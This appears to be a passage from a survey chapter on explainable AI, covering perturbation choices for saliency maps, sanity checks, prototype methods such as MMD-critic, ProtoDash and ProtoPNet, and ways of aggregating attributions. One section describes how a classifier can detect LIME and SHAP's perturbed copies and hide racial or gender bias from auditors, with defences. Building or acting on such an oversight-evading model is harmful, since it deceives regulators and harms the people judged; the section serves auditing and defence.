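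Fong and Vedaldi would have preferred plausible edits but had no way to generate them. Inpainting has since made such edits possible, and the dispute is now about whether they are desirable. Inpainting is meant to keep the edited copies close to ordinary photos, but it can also put back the evidence that someone meant to remove, as it did with the rose hips.

A robin detector might use only the red breast, returning 0.9 if it is visible and 0.1 if not. If hidden regions are filled with flat paint, the breast gets a Shapley value of 0.8 and the rest of the bird gets 0. Suppose a good image generator fills them instead. When the breast is hidden but the head and wings are visible, the generator paints a matching red breast, so the score stays at 0.9. When the whole bird is hidden, it paints a bush, and the score falls to 0.1. The breast and the rest of the bird now get 0.4 each, even though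 the detector doesn't use the head and wings.

The flat-paint map shows which pixels the detector uses, while the other map shows which parts of the photo carry information about the detector's answer. A developer looking for a bug probably wants the flat-paint map, although the paint itself may disrupt the network. The generator's own biases can also affect the explanation, and a reader can't tell from the map alone whether a pattern comes from the generator or from f.

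Blurring is a compromise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blur patches because this removes texture but keeps the colours. They concede that the result is still partly implausible and that a different edit would give different measurements. The best way to replace patches was still unsettled in 2026, when Lindl and colleagues tested LIME and found that realistic filling improved the maps only modestly.

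### Hiding a biased model

If a program can tell altered copies from real data, a developer can build a model that behaves well only on the copies. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to sell a discriminatory classifier for bail or credit decisions. Regulators can run the classifier but not read it, so they inspect it with LIME or SHAP.

Slack and colleagues plotted records from COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, together with the altered copies that LIME makes from them. The two groups were visibly separated. They then built a classifier that used race for inputs that looked like real records and a harmless feature for inputs that looked like copies. LIME and SHAP base their explanations mostly on a model's outputs for copies, so they identified the harmless feature as the basis for the classifier's decisions.

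Slack and colleagues repeated this with data on crime in 1,994 US communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants, where the hidden feature was gender. The results below are for records they held back from training.

| Dataset | Attack on LIME: harmless feature displaced the real one | Attack on SHAP: real feature lost first place | Attack on SHAP: decisions that matched the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
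| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for a meaningless feature went from 0 to 0.42. The classifiers built to fool LIME matched the biased model on every real record. Those built to fool SHAP matched it less often, as the last column shows. On the communities data, a quarter of the decisions differed from the biased model's.

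The attack was also less effective against SHAP when the harmless behaviour depended on two features at once, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and when no single feature accounts for that difference, some of it tends to be attributed to race.

These classifiers were deliberately crude, basing decisions only on race or gender. The data were tables rather than photos, but saliency maps have similar weaknesses. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others, who could make a saliency map show almost anything by changing the photo imperceptibly. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) concludes from such results that adopting LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP may be worse than using nothing. That seems too strong for a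 developer who is debugging their own model and has no reason to cheat, but it is a reasonable worry for an auditor facing a company that has one.

One defence is to make the copies more realistic, so that they are harder to detect. When Slack and colleagues weakened the part of the classifier that detects copies, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first again. The attack on LIME needed accurate detection, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45 and improved gradually as detection did. Auditors therefore have a separate reason to want realistic copies.

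Running a second method also helps, because the classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Adjusting the settings of one method does not help, since LIME was still fooled when Slack and colleagues varied the width of its weighting function from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features. Work on defences continues in *SHLIME* (2025), which uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiments as its point of reference.

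The biased COMPAS model labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and no one else, so an auditor with real records could have exposed the bias by counting the model's decisions by race. This is simpler than using altered copies of the records.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained network at all. They computed a map, replaced the network's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the original network learned should change a lot.

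They ran this test on several methods, including *guided backpropagation* and *Grad-CAM*. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works backwards through the layers, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activity in the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies their outputs.

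"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network for recognising objects, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same map at every stage, even when no trained weights were left.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. A person could still make out the bird in the photo after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so the image can remain visible in the map whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the outline of a picture survives even when the picture is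 multiplied by random numbers.

A second test randomised the training labels instead of the weights. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set but doing no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave positive results. Inside a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map, even when the weights are random.

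Viewers can easily mistake such a map for a good explanation, because they expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's edges.

### The dispute over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. A photo of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one could both respond mainly to it. A good method would then give similar maps for both.

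One study used tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one task, each image joined two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but both halves when the network was random. Because its map changed, guided backpropagation passes on this task, as does the plain gradient.

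This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. It does not validate the maps people had made with it from ordinary photos, where Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Another problem, which Binder and colleagues raise, is that noise does very well on the test. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with SSIM, an index that depends on the covariance between matching patches. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero, so the two maps would count as very different and the method would get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

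Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomised. The lower layers still don't respond to features they didn't respond to before, such as the smooth surface of a lake. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons are given new random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. When the more active group contributes positively, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output.

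They compared the methods on 1,000 photos by replacing the 30 patches that each method ranked highest in a photo with blurred ones. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the class score more than blurring those chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer, also chose patches that lowered the score more than those two methods' patches did.

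Several of these researchers invented LRP, and they also helped to develop the kind of test on which it did well. The test may also be flawed, because blurring removes edges, so a map that merely marks edges might score well. Still, the argument about noise does not depend on this experiment, and the researchers conclude only that randomisation should be used to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

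Findings about individual methods still conflict. Han and colleagues classify both guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM as independent of the model on theoretical grounds, but Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests and guided backpropagation passed Yona and Greenfeld's.

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise on the result. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. They report that both versions are more reliable than the original.

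Researchers still use the original idea in 2026, with varying caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a network as a complementary check and acknowledges the criticisms. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* uses the idea differently, comparing how often disturbing the top-ranked stop changes the decision of a trained network and of a random one. For one type of network, the decision changed only about 1.7 times as often in the trained network as in the random one, compared with 3.5 times or more for other types, so part of what the map picked up came from the architecture rather than from training.

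*READ* (2026), which introduces a saliency method for video models, randomises all the weights and reports that the maps from every method it compares change substantially. It also ranks the methods by how weakly their maps from before and after randomisation correlate, a use of this test that Binder and colleagues warned against. Its "random" control gets the worst possible correlation, 1.00, only because it does not depend on the weights and stays the same in both runs. A control that drew new noise for each run would have had a correlation near zero and ranked above most real methods.

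## How do prototypes and criticisms describe a whole dataset?

Nobody can look through a million photos, and a saliency map covers only one of them. One way to describe the whole collection is to show a person a few dozen real photos from it. These photos are not blurred or painted over, so off-distribution copies are not a problem. The hard part is choosing which photos to show.

People tend to over-generalise from typical cases, as Kim and colleagues point out in a talk on their method, MMD-critic. The method therefore first chooses prototypes, which are typical examples, and then looks for criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly.

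### Choosing prototypes

MMD-critic needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

> k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how quickly it falls.

The kernel makes it possible to compare a whole dataset x₁, …, xₙ with a small set S of m examples z₁, …, z_m chosen from it. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is a distance between the two sets. Its square is

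> MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The three sums run over all pairs within the dataset, all pairs of a data point and a prototype, and all pairs of prototypes. If S is the entire dataset, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition: the distance is the largest difference between a smooth function's average on one set and its average on the other, over a large family of such functions.

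The first term doesn't depend on S, so the best prototypes are those that maximise the rest with its sign reversed:

> J(S) = (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The first part of J rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. There are about 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand, too many to try, so MMD-critic searches greedily. It adds whichever example gives the highest J, and repeats this until it has as many prototypes as the user asked for.

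Take the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 9, with γ = 1, and ask for two prototypes. Points 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.990 and points 0.2 apart have 0.961. Points in different groups have practically none. The middle points of the two groups, 0.1 and 5.1, have the highest total similarity to the data, 1 + 0.990 + 0.990 = 2.980. For a single prototype, J is 2/7 of this total minus 1, or −0.149, so the two are practically tied for first place. Suppose the search takes 5.1. These are the options for the second prototype:

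| Second prototype | J | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5.2 | −0.148 | 0.531 |
| 9 | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.031 |

A second prototype next to the first gains almost nothing, because the penalty for redundancy cancels the reward. The search picks 0.1.

### Finding what the prototypes miss

MMD is a single number for the whole dataset. To see where the prototypes and the data differ, MMD-critic uses the *witness function*:

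> witness(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ).

The witness function at a point x is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive if the prototypes under-represent the data near x and negative if they over-represent it.

At 9, the witness is 1/7 − 0 = 0.143. At 0, it is 2.951/7 − 0.990/2 = −0.073, and it has nearly the same value throughout both groups. These values are slightly negative because each group holds three sevenths of the data but half of the prototypes. MMD-critic selects the non-prototype point with the largest absolute witness value as the criticism, which is 9.

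If the user wants several criticisms, taking the highest values in order might return several copies of one oddity. MMD-critic therefore searches greedily for the set C that maximises

> Σ |witness(x)| + log det K_C,

where the sum runs over C and K_C is the table of similarities between its members. The determinant is 1 if the criticisms are completely unlike each other, and close to 0 if two of them are nearly the same. For 0 and 0.2 it is 1 − 0.961² = 0.077, with a logarithm of about −2.6. That is far larger than any witness value here, so the two would not be chosen together.

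The second criticism in this example would be 0, 0.2, 5 or 5.2, which are all ordinary points. MMD-critic returns as many criticisms as the user requests, even if the data contains fewer unusual points. Whether a point is a prototype or a criticism also depends on how many of each we request. If we ask for three prototypes, the search adds 9, previously a criticism, as the third.

### The guarantee for greedy search

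Greedy search can miss the best set because the best first choice may not belong to the best pair. But a theorem from 1978 shows that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible J if J is 0 for the empty set, *monotone*, and *submodular*. J is monotone if adding an example never lowers it, and submodular if an example adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it.

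Szabó (2017), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, a set of slides named after the paper, gives sufficient conditions for both properties. No similarity may be negative, every example must have the same similarity k* to itself, and k* must exceed the sum of an example's similarities to all the others. Finally, every pair of different examples must satisfy

> k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

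For seven points with k* = 1, the limit is 1/424, or about 0.002. Neighbours in our example have a similarity of 0.99, so the guarantee doesn't apply. For 1,000 examples, the limit is about one billionth.

A Gaussian kernel can always meet these conditions if γ is large enough and no two examples are identical. But with such a kernel, every example has almost no similarity to any other, so J is practically 2/n − 1/m for any m prototypes. The guarantee therefore holds only when the choice of prototypes hardly affects J.

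The 63% guarantee also requires J to be monotone from the empty set onwards, which the conditions don't ensure. If different examples have a similarity of exactly zero, all the conditions hold, yet J drops from 0 for the empty set to 2/n − 1 for one prototype, which is negative for any dataset of three or more examples. The case for greedy search on real data therefore depends on how well it performs.

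### Giving prototypes weights

When the search added 9 as a third prototype, MMD² rose from 0.031 to 0.053. Each of the three prototypes counts equally, so 9 represents a third of the data although it makes up only a seventh of it.

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, fix this by giving each prototype a weight that cannot be negative. Let μⱼ be the average similarity of candidate j to the dataset, and K the table of similarities between candidates. ProtoDash looks for a small set of candidates, with weights w, that maximises

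> l(w) = wᵀμ − ½ wᵀKw.

At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate that the current prototypes under-represent most, which is the one with the largest μⱼ − (Kw)ⱼ, and then recomputes all the weights. This value is the witness function with the weights w in place of 1/m.

In the seven-point example, ProtoDash gives the points 0.1 and 5.1 weights of about 0.43 each, then adds the point 9 with a weight of 0.14. These weights are close to the share of the data each point represents, and MMD² falls to 0.00003. Gurumoorthy and colleagues define criticisms as the examples with the lowest weights or those farthest from the prototypes, so they don't need a separate search to find them.

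An example can have a weight of zero, so adding a candidate never lowers the score, and ProtoDash has a guarantee for any symmetric positive definite kernel. But the guarantee depends on the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalues of parts of K, and near-duplicates make that ratio tiny. For the examples 0 and 0.1 alone, the eigenvalues are about 0.01 and 1.99, a ratio of 0.005. The guarantee is then very weak, although the algorithm finds an excellent answer.

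ProtoDash can also choose examples from one dataset to represent another. The second dataset is then the explanation domain. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with 1,500 candidate images of handwritten digits and target sets that contained increasing proportions of a single digit. When the target set contained only one digit, ProtoDash chose almost only that digit, while MMD-critic and k-medoids, a clustering method that uses real examples as cluster centres, still chose a mixture. When the target set contained all digits equally, k-medoids did slightly better.

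Another test was to find a retailer's regular customers who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of the top 100 had joined the scheme by the following year. The result is useful to a retailer, but it is about customers rather than any model's reasoning.

### Digits, dogs and four participants

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic in three ways. The first test used the USPS dataset of handwritten digits. They gave each new image the label of its most similar prototype and counted the errors. Jitkrittum's (2017) journal club slides, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, reproduce the results. MMD-critic did about as well as or better than k-medoids and another prototype method, and its advantage was greatest for the first few prototypes. This supports the greedy search, but the test did not use the criticisms.

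They also compared two kernels. The "global" one was an ordinary Gaussian kernel on pixels, and the "local" one set the similarity of images with different labels to zero. The global kernel did slightly better. (Both kernels summarise the whole dataset, so these names have nothing to do with local and global explanations.)

The second test used photos of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The prototypes looked like ordinary pictures of each breed. The criticisms included a black-and-white photo, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The choices look sensible, but the test didn't measure how good they were.

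The third test was a pilot study with four participants, all men. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photo belonged to. Every participant answered 21 questions, of which the first three were practice, and saw the groups presented in four ways:

| Images shown for each group | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
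|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

Participants were most accurate with criticisms but fastest without them. One said the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the prototypes.

The study had four participants, so it cannot establish much. If the standard deviations describe variation between participants, and we treat the conditions as independent, the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms has a standard error of about 23 points. Even the 32.5-point advantage over random examples is about one and a half standard errors. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one. Their slides list three participants rather than four.

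The comparison also leaves out an important alternative. In the NIPS reviews of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), one reviewer wrote that the search for criticisms resembles outlier detection and should have been compared with it. Another suggested that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped participants just as much. The results don't rule out either possibility.

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) report less encouraging results from a larger experiment on a similar task, with 1,600 valid answers. Accuracy was 50.6% with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms, 53.2% with its prototypes alone, and 49.8% with random images. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 3 points, so none of these differences is clear. Criticisms helped with only one of the three methods they tried, although Stock and Cisse write that criticisms always helped.

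### Data or model?

Kim and colleagues define a method as interpretable if a person can correctly and efficiently predict its results. But the pilot study involved no classifier. Participants predicted which group of animals a photo belonged to, so the study measured how well they understood the data.

When the kernel compares raw pixels, the algorithm also describes only the data, because its formulas contain no model f. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna et al., 2018), a later paper by the same three researchers and Joydeep Ghosh, states that MMD-critic can be used to explore data but had not been extended to explain a model.

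Surveys can obscure what prototypes explain. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists MMD-critic and ProtoDash as global methods that are explainable by design. That label makes sense if the prototypes serve as a classifier, as in the USPS test, because they then explain that classifier. Using them this way doesn't mean they explain another network trained on the same photos.

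Describing data is worthwhile in itself. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) uses prototypes to explain how two datasets differ, for instance by showing the kind of example that one of them lacks. Some of its methods don't need a trained model. The natural way to explain f with MMD-critic is to include f in the kernel.

The seven-point example shows how much the kernel matters. Suppose a classifier f labels numbers below 2.5 "low" and all others "high". We can compare the original kernel with a much wider one, and with one that looks only at f's labels:

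| Kernel | Two prototypes | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−(x − y)²) | 0.1 and 5.1 | 9 |
| exp(−0.01(x − y)²) | 0.2 and 5 | 0 |
| 1 if f gives both the same label, otherwise 0 | Any "low" number and any "high" number | All tie |

With the wider kernel, the similarity between 9 and 5 is 0.85, so 9 no longer stands out. The witness is larger in magnitude at 0 (−0.067), where the prototypes over-represent the data, than at 9 (0.048). The criticism is therefore a point only 0.2 away from a prototype. Greedy search also fails to find the best pair of prototypes here, which is 0.2 and 5.2.

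With the third kernel, 9 is as good a prototype as 5.1 because f gives both the same label. An outlier in the data need not be an exception for the model. This kernel is too crude to be useful because it uses only the label, but the examples chosen with it do depend on f.

MMD-critic can also compare images using values from a network's hidden layers, which lie between the pixels and the labels. For their dog photos, Kim and colleagues used a kernel that compared lists of 2,048 numbers that a trained image network had computed for each photo, so the choice of prototypes depended on which photos that network represented similarly. Jitkrittum asked how much of the result was due to these numbers, and Kim and colleagues left the study of the kernel's effect to future work. *TraNCE* (2025) deliberately applies MMD-critic within a classifier, using the network's feature maps to choose image regions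 that are typical of a concept, such as an eye or a mouth.

A hidden layer shows what the network represents, but not necessarily what it uses to decide. Khanna and colleagues bring in more of the model with a *Fisher kernel*. For each example, they compute the gradient gᵢ of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which gives the direction in which training on that example would push the model. The kernel is

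> k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = gᵢᵀ I⁻¹ gⱼ,

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which rescales the gradients. Two examples are similar if they push the model in similar directions.

For logistic regression, the gradient is (y − p)x, where y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for two copies of the same dog photo, one of them mislabelled "not a dog", the factors y − p are 0.1 and −0.9. The two copies push the model in opposite directions, so their similarity is negative. A kernel on pixels would give them the maximum similarity of 1. Because their similarity measure takes labels into account, Khanna and colleagues can use their method to find mislabelled training data.

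Their method picks the training examples that best represent a set of test predictions under this kernel. The set can be a single prediction or all the predictions on the test set, so the same algorithm can explain the model on one instance or on the whole dataset. One special case of the method is the *influence function*, which estimates how a small change to one training example would affect one prediction.

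Stock and Cisse choose prototypes and criticisms without using a kernel. They change each photo in small steps designed to make the network misclassify it. Photos that the network still classifies correctly after ten steps become prototypes, and photos that it misclassifies after one step become criticisms.

They applied this to ImageNet's "basketball" class and compared a small selection of the results with the training photos:

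| | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | About 20% | 90% |

The training photos of basketball are balanced, so a summary of them would probably not have revealed the skew. Stock and Cisse then hand-picked pairs of similar photos online that differed mainly in the people's skin colour. The network labelled every photo with a Black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. They don't know what caused the bias. It may be that Black people appear more often in this class than in ImageNet's other classes, which nobody could discover from the basketball photos alone.

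### Networks that decide by prototypes

One can also build a model that uses prototypes to make its decisions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, did this with ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, which they trained to recognise 200 species of birds. Each species has ten prototypes, and each prototype is a patch of a training photo, such as a bird's head. The network classifies a photo in four steps:

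1. Convolutional layers turn the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² between its numbers and those of every cell. It converts this distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest score for each prototype over the 49 cells.
4. A final layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

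In one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The prototypes start as lists of numbers that training can adjust freely. Training pulls each photo towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that a person can look at it. Finally, they adjust the weights of the last layer. They report accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network with the same basic design.

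ProtoPNet offers both kinds of explanation. Its full set of 2,000 patches and their weights applies to every input, while the comparisons for one photo explain a single decision. The prototypes are part of the model, so changing one can change the prediction, which is an advantage over choosing examples for a finished classifier.

The similarity scores are still hard to interpret, because the network compares lists of numbers while a person compares pictures. Someone who sees only two matching patches, each showing a bird's head, may assume that the network is responding to the shape of the beak, when it might be responding to colour or to the leaves behind the bird. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes.

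*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. Both specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts could mislead its comparisons. Crafted noise is a harsh test that most neural networks would fail, but the JPEG result is more worrying in practice because compressed photos are very common.

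Neither experiment measures how often people see, in normal photos, the similarities that the network reports. *Evaluating Prototype Interpretability* describes a study in which crowd workers compared several prototype methods. Workers had to answer all seven qualifying questions correctly to take part, and three workers answered each set of ten questions. The study could rank the methods but could not show whether any of them produced interpretable prototypes, because even the best method might produce matches that most people find baffling.

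*This looks like what?* (2025) reviews the challenges facing these models. One known problem is that a species might have ten prototypes that all show nearly the same part. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by clustering features from large, general-purpose vision models to get a distinct set of parts for each class. It also proposes scores for how distinctive and how comprehensive the parts are. A set of parts could score well on both even if a person can't see why a new photo matches them.

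*This part looks alike this* (2025) identifies which features in tabular data make an instance and its prototype alike in ways that matter for the prediction. Given an ordinary black-box classifier and a set of prototypes, it estimates the importance of each shared feature and highlights those above the average. The reader gets a real example and something like a saliency map of its resemblance to the instance.

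## Can explanations of single instances be combined into an account of the whole model?

A method that explains one prediction can be repeated for every prediction in a dataset. For 10,000 photos, this gives 10,000 saliency maps. Together they describe the model on the whole dataset, but there are too many for a person to take in, so they need to be summarized. Methods for doing this range from taking a single average to giving a separate explanation for each of several groups. They lose different information, and most keep mistakes from the original explanations.

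### Averaging attributions

The shortest summary is one number per feature. If φ_j(x_i) is the Shapley value of feature j for instance i, a common measure of the feature's overall importance is

> I_j = (1/n) Σ |φ_j(x_i)|,

where the sum runs over all n instances. The absolute values are necessary because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel.

This average does not distinguish how strongly a feature matters from how often it matters. A feature with a Shapley value of 2 for one person in 100 and 0 for everyone else has an average of 0.02, the same as a feature with a value of 0.02 for everyone. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model that predicts mortality from health records, in which blood protein has a low average importance but can be among the most important features for a particular person.

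*Explainable AI for Trees* addresses this by plotting every Shapley value instead of the average. Each feature has a row in which each person is a dot. The dot's position shows the person's Shapley value for that feature, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. In the row for age, the dots for old people lie on the higher-risk side and those for young people lie on the lower-risk side.

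Averaging also removes some errors but not others. Random errors cancel in an ordinary average, but not in an average of absolute values. Suppose a feature has no effect, but its estimated Shapley values have a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ because we sampled too few subsets. The mean absolute value of these estimates will be about 0.8σ, however many instances we include. Errors that all the explanations share don't cancel in either kind of average. The classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME succeeded on every COMPAS record in their test, so averaging LIME's explanations would not have exposed it.

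### Averaging curves

An average can also show how the output changes with a feature. To compute the *partial dependence* of f on feature j, set that feature to a value v in every record, leave the other features alone, and average the outputs:

> PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of x_i).

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each instance, called an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve. An ICE curve explains a single instance using perturbed copies that differ from it in only one feature. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

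Let f = x₁ · x₂, where x₂ is +1 for half of the instances and −1 for the other half. The ICE curve for x₁ is a straight line, with slope 1 for instances where x₂ = +1 and slope −1 for the rest. When x₁ is set to any value v, half of the outputs are v and half are −v, so the partial dependence curve is flat at zero. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by 1 for every instance, but the increases and decreases cancel in the average.

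The mean absolute Shapley value detects x₁, but it has a different limitation. Comparing f with a second model, h = (x₁ + x₂)/2, shows this when x₁ is also +1 or −1 equally often, independently of x₂.

| Summary for x₁ | f = x₁ · x₂ | h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of each ICE curve | +1 or −1 | 1/2 |
| Slope of the partial dependence curve | 0 | 1/2 |
| Mean Shapley value | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

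Raising x₁ raises every output of h but lowers half the outputs of f, yet the mean absolute Shapley values are the same for both models. The plot with one dot per instance would distinguish them. For h, all the dots with a high x₁ have positive Shapley values, while for f they are split evenly between positive and negative.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls this loss *aggregation bias*. It usually occurs because features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The paper uses COMPAS as an example of how averaging can hide a bias the model has learned, even when individual explanations reveal it.

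Plotting the ICE curves along with their average is a simple precaution. The average is a useful summary if the curves have similar shapes, as *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes. Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) shifts them all to meet at the centre of the input range, which makes differences in slope easier to see.

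Diverging curves show an interaction, but not which other feature is involved. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) therefore combines the curves with a decision tree fitted to the model's outputs. In a simulated example, the curves for one feature diverged, and the tree's splits correctly showed an interaction with a second feature.

ICE curves can be wrong for the same reason as saliency maps. Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can create off-distribution inputs, such as a two-year-old with thirty years of work experience. If the model behaves oddly on these inputs, that behavior affects the individual curves and therefore their average.

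Explanations are harder to average for photos than for tables because the same pixel can show different things in different photos. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) includes heatmaps for several photos of ships, which highlight the wheelhouse in one photo and the sails or the bow in others. The average heatmap for ships highlights the centre of the image, which shows little more than where ships usually appear in photos.

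### Selecting a few instances

Ribeiro and colleagues' *submodular pick* keeps a few explanations whole and discards the rest. The user chooses a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The algorithm then searches for B instances whose explanations cover the features that matter most across the dataset.

Let W_ij be the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in LIME's explanation of instance i. The overall importance of the feature is I_j = √(Σ W_ij), with the sum over all instances. The coverage of a set V of instances is

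> c(V) = Σ I_j, over every feature j with W_ij > 0 for at least one i in V.

Each feature counts only once, even if several chosen explanations include it, so choosing two similar explanations adds little coverage. The search is greedy, like MMD-critic's, but its 63% guarantee holds for any dataset because coverage is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty set.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post included the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. A word that turns up in many explanations gets a high I_j, so submodular pick tends to choose a post whose explanation includes it.

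They tested the selection with a simulated user. To product reviews, they added ten artificial features that correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature in the explanations it was shown and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. With LIME's explanations, it chose the better forest more often under submodular pick than under random selection, especially when it saw only a few instances. A real user might not recognise bad features as reliably.

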